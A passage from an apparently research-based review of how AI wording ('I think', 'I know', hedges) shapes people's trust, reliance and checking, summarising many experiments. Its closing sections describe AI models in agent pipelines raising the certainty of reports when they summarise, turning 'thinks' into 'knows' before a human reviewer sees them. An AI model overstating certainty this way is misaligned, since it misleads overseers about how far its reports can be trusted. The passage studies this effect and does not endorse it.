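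The hedges also differed in more than the pronoun. Some of the first-person ones included "I'd guess", and none of the impersonal ones used that verb. People hardly ever relied on "I'm guessing" in Marvin's trivia game, so the verb could account for part of what looks like an effect of "I". Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-person messages engaged people more, and they warn that "I" might therefore also strengthen an unjustified expression of confidence. They didn't test this.

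"I" probably did not work by making the system seem more human. Participants rated how human-like it was on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.00 with first-person hedges, 3.13 with impersonal hedges and 3.07 with no hedges, and they did not differ significantly.

### Which answers a hedge improves

The hedges raised accuracy in an experiment where the AI was wrong half the time and people did best without it. A more reliable system might get the opposite result, because a hedge also puts people off correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct:

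| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

"I'm not sure" cost people 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 points when it was wrong. Suppose that an answer has a probability *a* of being right. Adding the hedge then changes the reader's chance of ending up with the correct answer by

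(1 − *a*) × 8.4 − *a* × 3.0 points,

which is positive only if *a* is below 8.4/11.4, or about 0.74. For "It's not clear", the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the limit is 15.2/26.9, or about 0.57. On these figures, an answer that is 65% likely to be right is worth hedging in the first person but not impersonally.

The limits are rough because they depend on small differences between percentages and treat all mistakes as equally serious. People might also respond more strongly to hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers. But by this calculation, adding "I'm not sure" to every answer would be a bad policy for a system that is right 90% of the time, because it would lower readers' accuracy by about two percentage points.

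Some of the gain on wrong answers probably came from people checking the answers themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 23.0% of the unhedged answers and 34.1% of the hedged ones. The increase in the impersonal group, from 19.2% to 26.9%, was not significant.

### "Here's what I found"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the pronoun "I" in replies that expressed no doubt. Their 2,165 American participants asked what looked like a chatbot 20 scripted questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. Every reply began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", depending on the participant's group, and was otherwise identical. Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the replies aloud.

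After each reply, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. The accuracy and risk ratings roughly correspond to the probability *p* and the loss *c* in the threshold formula.

Across all the questions, using "I" had no effect on any of these ratings, or on how trustworthy or human-like people found the system as a whole. The voice raised the accuracy ratings and made the system seem more human-like by less than a point on a scale that went up to 25, but it did not make the system seem more trustworthy.

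The pronoun did matter for particular topics. Replies about medication seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on with "I", which should make readers more willing to act on them. Career advice seemed less accurate and riskier with "I". Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert in the detailed replies about drugs, but like someone with an opinion in the replies about careers. Similarly, in Juanchich and colleagues' football study, "I" made the expert seem more knowledgeable but did not do so for the novice.

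This is still weak evidence for a general rule. Cohn and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the results, and "I" did not make participants less likely to say they would check the medication replies. If people feel surer of an answer but check it just as often, the pronoun hasn't changed what they do.

The phrase may also have been too easy to ignore because it introduced all 20 replies. "Found" implies that somebody looked the answer up, whether the subject is "I" or "the system". "I think" and "the system thinks" don't give that reassurance, so readers might pay more attention to who is doing the thinking.

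In a later paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers compared 1,530 American adults from four generations, again with "I" or "the system" and with or without a voice. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than the other generations did, rated its replies as less accurate and saw it as less human, but they did not respond differently to the pronoun or the voice. As before, "I" had no overall effect.

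The topics people said they would check also varied with age. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would check information about medication and health disorders, while the youngest group was more likely to say so about cooking. The topic of an answer seems to affect whether people want to check it more than the pronoun does.

### People who believe that ChatGPT knows things

Readers can credit an AI system with knowledge whether or not it calls itself "I". Mind attribution is the judgement that a system has mental states, such as knowing, planning or feeling. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied whether people who attribute mental states to ChatGPT are also more willing to take its advice.

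Their 410 American participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from participants in an earlier study, which let the researchers control the quality of the advice. The advice disagreed with the participant's answer 39% of the time, and in 58% of those cases the participant switched.

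Either before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. Ten of them, including knowing, memory, planning and reasoning, formed a group the researchers call intelligence. The other ten, including happiness, fear and guilt, formed a group they call experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Among those who credited it with little or no experience, people who rated its intelligence 20 points higher accepted about six percentage points more of the conflicting advice. People who credited it with more experience took less of its advice, although that relationship was weaker.

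"Know" and "feel" therefore belong to different groups of beliefs, which were associated with opposite behaviour. The Associated Press's Stylebook treats verbs of thinking and feeling alike, but whether readers rely on factual answers may depend much more on whether they think a system knows things than on whether they think it has feelings.

The results are correlations, though, because nobody tried to change what participants believed about ChatGPT. Crediting it with knowledge may lead people to take its advice, but someone who already trusts it for other reasons might both rate its abilities highly and accept its answers. Habits could also influence both beliefs and behaviour. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. The result also concerns all ten intelligence ratings combined, so it doesn't isolate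 the belief that ChatGPT knows things.

Taking more of the advice did not help participants. They were right 62.7% of the time before they saw it and 63.1% afterwards, because the advice was no more accurate than they were. Intelligence ratings were also unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, even when participants gave them after the task. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct, so they had little chance to adjust their beliefs to the quality of the advice.

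Colombatto and colleagues also asked people how likely ChatGPT was to be conscious. Those who gave higher ratings said that they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). Their behaviour was strong evidence against the idea that believing an AI is conscious makes people rely on it more, although a survey of trust alone would have suggested that it does.

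Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, likewise found that seeing a system as capable differs from seeing it as human. Across more than 2,000 interactions with language models, people placed more trust in models they considered competent, but perceived competence did not predict how human-like a model seemed. In Cohn and colleagues' 2024 study, participants who saw the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy. However, the study's human-likeness score included a rating of competence, which could be responsible for much of that relationship.

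### Descriptions of AI as something that thinks

To find out whether beliefs about AI minds cause reliance, researchers would have to change those beliefs, which an explicit message can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a 2025 paper, describes two experiments with five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions but otherwise gave the same information. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people credited them with.

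A verb in a news story or an advertisement is a much weaker message. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested short descriptions of 16 fictional products, such as a financial adviser and a language tutor, in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They wrote two versions of each description, one that treated the product like a person and one that did not. The 954 participants chose between two products of the same kind, one described in each way. Some chose the product they would trust more themselves, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

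When asked about personal trust, people chose the product described in human-like terms in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51.0%). If each choice was independent, the true share could plausibly be from 49.6% to 52.4%, so any overall effect must have been small. The share was almost the same, 50.9%, for the question about better output.

One type of product description tested by Inie and colleagues used verbs such as "know", "believe" and "decide". In the first of two studies, people chose the products described this way 56.5% of the time when asked about personal trust. In the second, the researchers used the same type of wording for different products, and the share fell to 49.8%.

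The first study used verbs such as "know" and "believe" for recommendation systems and personal assistants. The second study used them for tutoring and shopping apps, and described recommendation systems and personal assistants as agents that "collect", "monitor" or "choose" instead. People still favoured the human-like versions of the recommendation systems and personal assistants about 55% of the time. The preference in the first study may therefore have had more to do with the products than with the verbs.

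In their comments, some participants said they disliked both products and picked the one that could do less harm, for instance because it dealt with hobbies rather than money. Others wanted a human expert to be in control, and sometimes assumed that one was, even though the description didn't mention it. These considerations were unrelated to the verb and could easily outweigh its effect.

### Longer texts and opinions about AI

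In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 American participants each read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers about either language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them".

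Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, which produced 13 measures of opinion. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and the effect of AI on society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

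A verb such as "thinks" might make people more willing to act on an AI's answer by making the AI seem to blame for mistakes. Hou and colleagues' survey bears on this idea. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for some harm, and reading about an AI that "thinks" did not lead them to put more of the blame on the AI.

Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were less positive about the effect of AI on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions about the effect on society had changed as if they hadn't, and 37 times as probable for safety testing. A single reading session can therefore change people's opinions. But the experiment may still have been unable to detect a small effect of wording, because adding a warning about catastrophe changes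 a text far more than replacing a verb does.

These results give little reason to expect that the Associated Press's advice will quickly change what newspaper readers think about AI. Hou and colleagues leave open whether the language has an effect when people encounter it repeatedly, which an experiment lasting less than an hour can't measure. Someone who follows the news may read that AI "thinks" or "knows" hundreds of times a year, and even a small change in opinion could matter across a large population.

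### Why a verb might matter in an answer but not in a description

Neither experiment on descriptions measured reliance. Inie and colleagues asked which product people would trust, and Hou and colleagues asked for their opinions on AI in general. Neither gave participants an answer that might be wrong. Attitudes are an uncertain guide to behaviour. For example, the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested lowered agreement with the AI's answers but barely changed ratings of trustworthiness.

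The verb also serves a different purpose in a description than in an answer. "I think it's Nouakchott" helps the reader judge how far to trust that answer, and someone who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania may have little else to go on. "Nobody understands how these models think" contains no such information, and replacing "think" with "work" would remove nothing that helps with a decision. If verbs affect action mainly because they are clues to whether a claim is true, they should have clear effects in answers and weak ones in descriptions, and the experiments so far fit that pattern.

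These results may also have a simpler explanation. The experiments on descriptions changed many expressions at once and never compared "know" with "think". Their human-like versions contained both kinds of verb, along with phrases such as "smart engines". If "knows" increased trust and "thinks" reduced it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

An interface that displays "the assistant knows it's Nouakchott" both describes the system and gives an answer that somebody may act on. ShapeBot's explanations came close to this, because they appeared beside its guess about a shape and sometimes referred to ShapeBot by name. According to Kim and colleagues, people's reliance depended on the subject ("I" or "ShapeBot") as well as the verb. So a third-person verb can change behaviour when it comes with an answer, although similar verbs in a product description or news article have had little effect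 on opinions.

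## How experience with a system changes what its verbs mean

A reader who sees "I know it's Nouakchott" in an assistant's first answer can judge the phrase only by how other people and systems use it. After a hundred answers, the same reader may have noticed how often this assistant is right when it uses those words. Each answer is a chance to learn, because the reader decides whether to act on the claim, finds out whether it was true, and adjusts how much to trust the phrase.

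Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model this process for an AI that states percentages. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the reader's own estimate that the AI is right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the estimate regardless of the stated confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the estimate changes when the stated confidence changes. After each answer, *b* and *w* both change in proportion to the reader's error, the gap between *v* and the truth (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong).

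Participants in their experiment started with a baseline trust of about 0.60 and a sensitivity of about 0.69, so they took "80%" to mean roughly 83%. Suppose an answer given as "80%" turns out to be wrong. At the learning rates estimated for people who used an overconfident AI, baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.83, to 0.22, and sensitivity falls slightly, to 0.63. The same reader then takes the next "80%" to mean 75%. If the action threshold is 0.8, this reader would have acted on the first answer but won't act on the next.

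The experiment used numbers, but the distinction between baseline trust and sensitivity is useful for verbs too. A reader who loses baseline trust should act less often after both "I know" and "I think", while one who loses sensitivity should treat the two more alike.

### Fifty rounds with Marvin

After the one-off trivia game, Zhou and colleagues recruited three new groups of 25 people for a version in which players could learn from experience. In each of 50 rounds, a player saw a question and Marvin's full answer, chose whether to rely on that answer or look up the correct one, and then got feedback. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with no points, the same as one who always looked the answer up.

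In the first group, confident phrases always came with correct answers and doubtful phrases with wrong ones. Players relied on the confident phrases 94% of the time in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds. Their reliance on the doubtful phrases fell from 7% to about 1%.

For the second group, Marvin gave five overconfident answers in the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (it is Port Vila), and was calibrated in the last 30. Players made the right choice 76% of the time while Marvin was miscalibrated and only 86% of the time afterwards. The third group instead saw five correct answers that expressed doubt. These players made the right choice 66% of the time at first and 98% later, about the same as the group whose Marvin was calibrated throughout.

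The overconfident answers also made players rely more on doubtful phrases, 9% of the time against 3% in the comparison group, although every answer with such a phrase was wrong. If half of the later answers expressed doubt, this reliance explains less than 5 of the 14 percentage points of mistakes. Most of the rest must have come from players looking up correct answers that sounded certain, perhaps one in five of them. The lasting damage was therefore mainly under-reliance. A loss of sensitivity would also make players rely less on phrases that expressed certainty and more on doubtful ones.

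Zhou and colleagues call these players overreliant in the first 20 rounds because they relied on 81% of the answers phrased with certainty, when only 66% of those answers were correct. But relying on an answer that was 66% likely to be right earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earned nothing, so a player who couldn't tell which answers were wrong should have relied on all of them.

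The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some slow learners, so the near-perfect scores may overstate how well people learn.

### Why overconfidence did more lasting damage

Both kinds of error left a player one point worse off than the better choice would have. A player who trusted a wrong answer that began "I'm sure" lost a point instead of getting zero for looking it up, and a player who looked up a correct answer that began "I'm not certain" got zero instead of gaining a point. People often mind a loss more than a missed gain, which could explain why players remembered the overconfident answers for longer.

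*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found a similar imbalance when an AI stated its confidence as a percentage. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. After ten answers with calibrated confidence, one group saw five wrong answers with at least 70% confidence, and another saw five correct answers with at most 40%. The remaining 45 answers were calibrated.

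Players who had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, against 7 cents in a group that saw only calibrated answers. Underconfident answers reduced bets less, but players still earned only 4.2 cents per round afterwards, compared with 4.0 after overconfident answers and 5.2 in the calibrated group. Marvin's players may have recovered fully from underconfidence only because they had two options. Someone whose estimate has dropped from 0.95 to 0.8 will still rely on Marvin at equal stakes, but may bet less.

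A single confident error had no clear effect on bets, but nine cut later earnings to 2.9 cents per round. Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in one subject, either maths or trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other by 0.53 cents. An assistant that says "I know" and is wrong about case law might therefore make users doubt it when it says "I know" about capital cities.

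However, overconfidence doesn't always do lasting damage. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, 200 people used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right, and learned after each prediction whether it was. The AI was overconfident in all 50 rounds for one group and underconfident in all 50 for another. In the last ten rounds, the two groups predicted correctly about as often (87% and 88%) as people with an unbiased AI (86%). In Li and Steyvers's model, people also didn't generally punish errors more than they rewarded success. Baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers when the AI was overconfident, but faster after correct answers when it was underconfident.

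The main difference is that this AI never changed, so its users could learn once that "90%" meant less than 90% and keep relying on that. Marvin's players learned to distrust "I'm sure" just before it became reliable. The same could happen when a developer replaces a model with a better-calibrated one, because regular users will interpret the new model's phrases as they did the old one's.

People found it much harder to learn that an AI was more often wrong when it stated high confidence. In a fourth group, whose AI behaved this way, 44% failed to learn the pattern. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the stated confidence instead of treating it as a sign of error.

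### "I think" from a confident system and from a hesitant one

The other phrases a system uses can also change what a verb means. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play the hidden-answer game with two agents. Both agents used the same 20 moderate phrases, such as "I think it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used ten phrases expressing certainty and the other used ten expressing doubt.

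People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the hesitant one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) They relied on "I think it's" 18% more often when it came from the hesitant agent. This fits the account that "I think" sounds weak because the speaker could have said something stronger. When an agent often says "I'm certain", its "I think" suggests that it wasn't certain this time, but for an agent that never says "I'm certain", "I think" may be its most confident phrase.

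People adjust to human speakers in a similar way. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen studied how listeners adapt to individual speakers' use of uncertainty expressions. Schuster's dissertation, *Semantic-pragmatic adaptation*, reports that brief exposure is enough to change what listeners expect. *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* reports that some listeners adapt more than others.

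The five-point gap is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper's significance test appears to count 1,000 random resamplings of the data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look significant. Each agent's moderate phrases produced about 1,000 decisions. If those decisions are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points and would only just pass the usual significance test.

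In a second experiment in *REL-A.I.*, people relied on 58.5% of answers with moderate phrases about mathematics and 59.8% about abstract algebra, but only 49.6% about law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation, which would make this another effect of experience, though with older technology. Participants may also have felt less able to work out an algebra problem themselves. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when it concerns a common event than a rare one, so a phrase might also sound surer in a subject where people expect the AI to be right.

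The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to a random half of one agent's answers. The greetings made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.68 points on average. By the same rough calculation as before, the standard error is about as large as the effect.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger figure: people rely 30% more on systems they perceive as more competent. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the greetings at random but not the perceptions. People may have relied on the greeting agent because they thought it was competent, or rated it highly because they had just relied on it. Higher perceived competence also doesn't always go with more reliance. In the experiment with the confident and hesitant agents, participants rated the hesitant agent as less competent (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5) but relied more on its moderate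 phrases.

### Stated confidence against a track record

Once people know how often a system has been right, they may pay less attention to how sure it sounds. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict whether participants in speed dating events would want to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction with its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After 20 predictions, they learned that the AI had been right either 55% or 95% of the time, then made 20 more.

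For some people the AI's confidence was always between 50% and 80%, and for others always between 80% and 100%. Higher confidence made people think the AI was more likely to be right, both before and after they learned its record. Among people whose AI turned out to be right 55% of the time, the increase before they learned this was about seven points. But higher confidence had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI. People who learned that the AI had been right 95% of the time switched to its answer much more often than those who learned it had been right 55% of the time (a difference of 0.75 standard deviations).

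One explanation, which Rechkemmer and Yin also consider, is that an increase of this size moved few people past the point at which they would act. The researchers also suggest that the question about belief may have exaggerated the effect, because people answered it on the same scale as the stated confidence and could have stayed close to the number they had just seen.

Despite this result, "I know" may still matter to users who know a system's record. Each person in this experiment saw only high or only low confidence, so the confidence gave them little help in telling one answer from another. Users who know that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell from that figure which answers are wrong, but a change from "I know" to "I think" might help them.

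### When users seldom find out

Participants in these experiments got prompt feedback on how well the AI had done. Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine or a contract may not find out for months, if at all, that the answer was wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice an AI's miscalibrated confidence without feedback. The AI helped them identify American cities in photographs and was right 70% of the time. After ten photographs, only 26% of those whose AI averaged 80% confidence recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those whose AI averaged 60% recognised that it was underconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and showed them which answers were right. About three-quarters then recognised it, but the AI's help improved their final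 answers barely more than in the first experiment. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its correct ones. People with the underconfident AI rejected about as many correct suggestions as before.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without feedback on a model's performance, people rely on it according to how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. This is a poor test of an assistant, because people mostly ask it about things they don't know.

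Feedback that an AI is unhelpful may not be enough to stop people relying on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people without feedback changed their minds to match the AI in 89% of the final trials when they had been unsure of their own answer, and in 44% when they had been confident. Reliance fell to around chance level, 21%, only when people were very confident in their own answer and had feedback that the AI was consistently unhelpful.

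In ordinary use, the verb can affect which mistakes people discover. Suppose an assistant begins 100 answers with "I know" and 100 with "I think", and 80 of each are right. A user who checks 10 of the "I know" answers and 60 of the "I think" answers will find about 2 errors after "I know" and 12 after "I think". The error rate is 20% for both, but a user who remembers the errors and forgets how many answers they checked will believe that "I think" answers are much less reliable. The user would then keep their mistaken first impression of the verbs.

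An experiment in which people see each phrase only once, or get no feedback, can therefore overstate or understate the effect on regular users. If "I know" comes with more accurate answers and users learn this, the difference in effect between "know" and "think" could grow, as it did between certain and doubtful phrases for the first group of Marvin's players. If users learn that the verbs are unreliable, the difference should shrink. If they seldom learn how reliable the verbs are, it may stay close to what they first assumed.

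There is little evidence on which of these happens over months. Dhuliawala and colleagues' game took under seven minutes on average, and Li and Steyvers's experiment about nine. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, but this may be because people who trust it use it more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for studies that follow users over time and suggests comparing what users report with records such as chat logs.

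## Effects on checking, approving and stopping what an AI system proposes

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software. While clearing disk space, it might ask its supervisor, "I know this folder is unused. Delete it?" The supervisor can approve the deletion, check whether any program still uses the folder, escalate the question to a colleague who knows the server better, or stop the agent. An oversight decision is a choice among these four options.

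Approving takes seconds, but a mistaken approval may result in lost data. Checking takes the reviewer's time. Escalating also takes a colleague's time and delays the work, but the colleague may notice something the reviewer would miss. Stopping the agent prevents further harm but also ends any useful work it was doing.

The earlier calculation treated the downside of checking, *k*, as fixed. For a reviewer who has one hour and three hours' worth of reports, the downside is larger, because checking one report means not checking another. It then makes sense to start with the reports where a minute of checking prevents the most expected harm, which depends on both the chance of an error and the damage it would do. A report that is 5% likely to be wrong about a customer database should usually come before one that is 30% likely to be wrong about the colour of a button. A verb such as "knows"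 or "thinks" can help the reviewer judge how likely an error is, but not how much damage it would do.

"I think" can be enough to justify stopping an action even when it is too little to justify approving one. For example, an agent might write "I think this command will erase the only backup". If heeding a true warning does nine times as much good as a needless stop does harm, stopping is justified when the probability that the warning is true exceeds 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. A reviewer who has learned to discount "I think" in requests for approval could make a serious mistake by discounting it in this warning.

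### Telling right reports from wrong ones

A verb could help a reviewer tell right reports from wrong ones, or it could just make the reviewer approve more of everything. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. It needs two rates: *H*, the share of right reports that the reviewer approves without checking, and *F*, the share of wrong reports that the reviewer approves without checking. From these it calculates

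sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity is zero when the reviewer approves right and wrong reports at the same rate. The criterion falls as the reviewer becomes more willing to approve.

In this invented example, an agent sends 100 reports, 20 of them wrong, and a check always reveals whether a report is right. The reviewer approves 50% of the reports without checking them when all use "thinks", and 80% when all use "knows", whether or not the reports are right. The last two rows of the table describe a different agent, which uses "knows" in 60 reports, 6 of them wrong, and "thinks" in 40 reports, 14 of them wrong. Its reviewer checks the "thinks" reports first.

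| Wording of the reports | Checks | Right reports approved unchecked | Wrong reports approved unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks" in all 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| "Knows" in all 100 | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| "Thinks" more often when wrong | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| "Thinks" more often when wrong | 20 | 67 | 13 |

When every "thinks" is changed to "knows", the reviewer makes 30 fewer checks and approves six more wrong reports. The reviewer still can't tell right reports from wrong ones (sensitivity stays at zero) but approves more readily (the criterion falls from 0 to −0.84). The reviewer avoids five checks for each additional mistake, so if a check takes ten minutes, the change saves time overall only if a mistake takes less than 50 minutes to correct. Approving more reports isn't always worse, since some reviewers spend hours checking things that hardly matter.

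The second agent's verbs help the reviewer choose which reports to check. With 50 checks, the reviewer can cover all 40 "thinks" reports and 10 of the others, and approves only 5 wrong reports instead of 10. Sensitivity rises from zero to about 0.83. With only 20 checks, the benefit is smaller because the reviewer approves half of the "thinks" reports without checking them.

An experiment can't distinguish these cases unless it gives separate approval rates for right and wrong reports.

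A phrase unrelated to whether a report is correct can still improve decisions if it makes people check, because checking separates right reports from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues placed first-person hedges at random, and these probably reduced overreliance partly by prompting people to check.

### "I don't know" when an AI answer is available

Before checking or escalating, a reviewer has to recognise that they don't know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this step in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

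The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. If the model were usually right, a drop in people's "I don't know" answers would mean little, because following good advice is sensible. The three newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest one.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

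The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| Experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

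*Share of answers in which participants declined to answer.*

When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, money made them consult it slightly less often. In one experiment, they did so 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Money also raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI, from 11% to 16% in the same experiment. But these people still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI, even with a reminder before every question. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, and found no sign that it did.

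Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have a fluent answer in front of them need less knowledge of their own before they feel ready to respond. The confidence ratings in the first of the three money experiments fit a simpler explanation, that people overestimated their chance of being right. At these stakes, answering is worthwhile when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Among people playing for money, average confidence was 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it. If those ratings roughly match what people thought their chances were, answering with the AI's help was a reasonable choice given their badly mistaken estimate, and a lower standard isn't needed to explain it.

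The mistake was expensive relative to the stakes. With the AI, people playing for money answered correctly 17% of the time, declined to answer 2% of the time, and answered wrongly 81% of the time. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent without the AI. Someone who always declined would have lost nothing.

These results suggest that it is risky to rely on reviewers to escalate whenever they are unsure, since an AI's answer can remove the feeling of being unsure. They don't show how often this happens with an AI that is usually right. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of the AI's answers, so the experiments can't show whether people would have answered "I don't know" more often if the AI had said "I think" instead of "I know".

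### Opening the source

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, did vary the wording, but had only six participants. They answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers began "I'm not sure", and each answer linked to a source that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants could open the source before accepting or rejecting the answer, but couldn't search elsewhere.

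Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began "I'm not sure" and for 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. A designer would hope for this pattern, in which people check the source when an answer expresses doubt and use what they find to decide whether to accept it.

The effect on decisions overall was much smaller. "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it fitted. Each group had 60 answers, so the differences were six answers and four answers.

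The published averages are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted all 56 answers with an unrelated source but only about 40 of the 64 with a supporting one, even though they had no obvious way to tell the two kinds apart without opening it. The study justifies running a larger experiment, but it doesn't provide a basis for estimating how much checking a hedge would cause.

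"I'm not sure" expresses more doubt than "I think", and the pilot had no answers with "I know", so neither set of experiments measured how "think" and "know" affect checking. A programmer reviewing code or a doctor signing off a treatment plan has other evidence and more to lose than a quiz player, and could respond to the wording more or less strongly.

### How "thinks" can become "knows" in a summary

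A reviewer may never see the words the agent first wrote. When several agents work on a task, one model often summarises another's report before a person reads it. The wording could change like this:

1. The agent that searched for the folder writes, "I think the folder is unused. I've searched two of the three servers."
2. A second model shortens this to "The folder is unused."
3. A third model, which prepares the reviewer's screen, writes "The agent knows the folder is unused."

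Nobody has searched the third server in the meantime. The second step already removes the doubt, since people in the hidden-answer experiments treated plain statements much like confident ones. The third step adds an endorsement, because "knows" implies that what follows is true. The reviewer may reasonably assume that whoever wrote the screen had confirmed the folder is unused.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models changed how certain a text sounded in up to 75% of their rewrites. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a claim as to lower it. In a task on medical communication, the tendency to raise certainty grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. That task included cautious statements, for example that lung disease "possibly" explained a finding, "among other diagnoses".

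Even a small chance of losing a hedge adds up. If each rewriting had a 15% chance of dropping "I think" and nothing ever restored it, the phrase would survive five rewritings with a probability of 0.85⁵, or 44%. More than half of the hedges would be gone. (The 15% is invented.)

This could do more damage than an increase in approvals. In the table of 100 reports, the second agent's verbs were useful because they differed between right and wrong reports. If a summary turns all of them into "knows", the reviewer can no longer tell which reports to check first. If the reviewer then spreads 50 checks at random, wrong approvals go back up from 5 to 10.

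In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, instructing the model to preserve the level of certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Setting the model to always choose the most probable next word made the problem worse. Showing the agent's original sentence beside the summary would avoid the problem when the reviewer has time to read the full report.

### How models read "I know" and "I believe"

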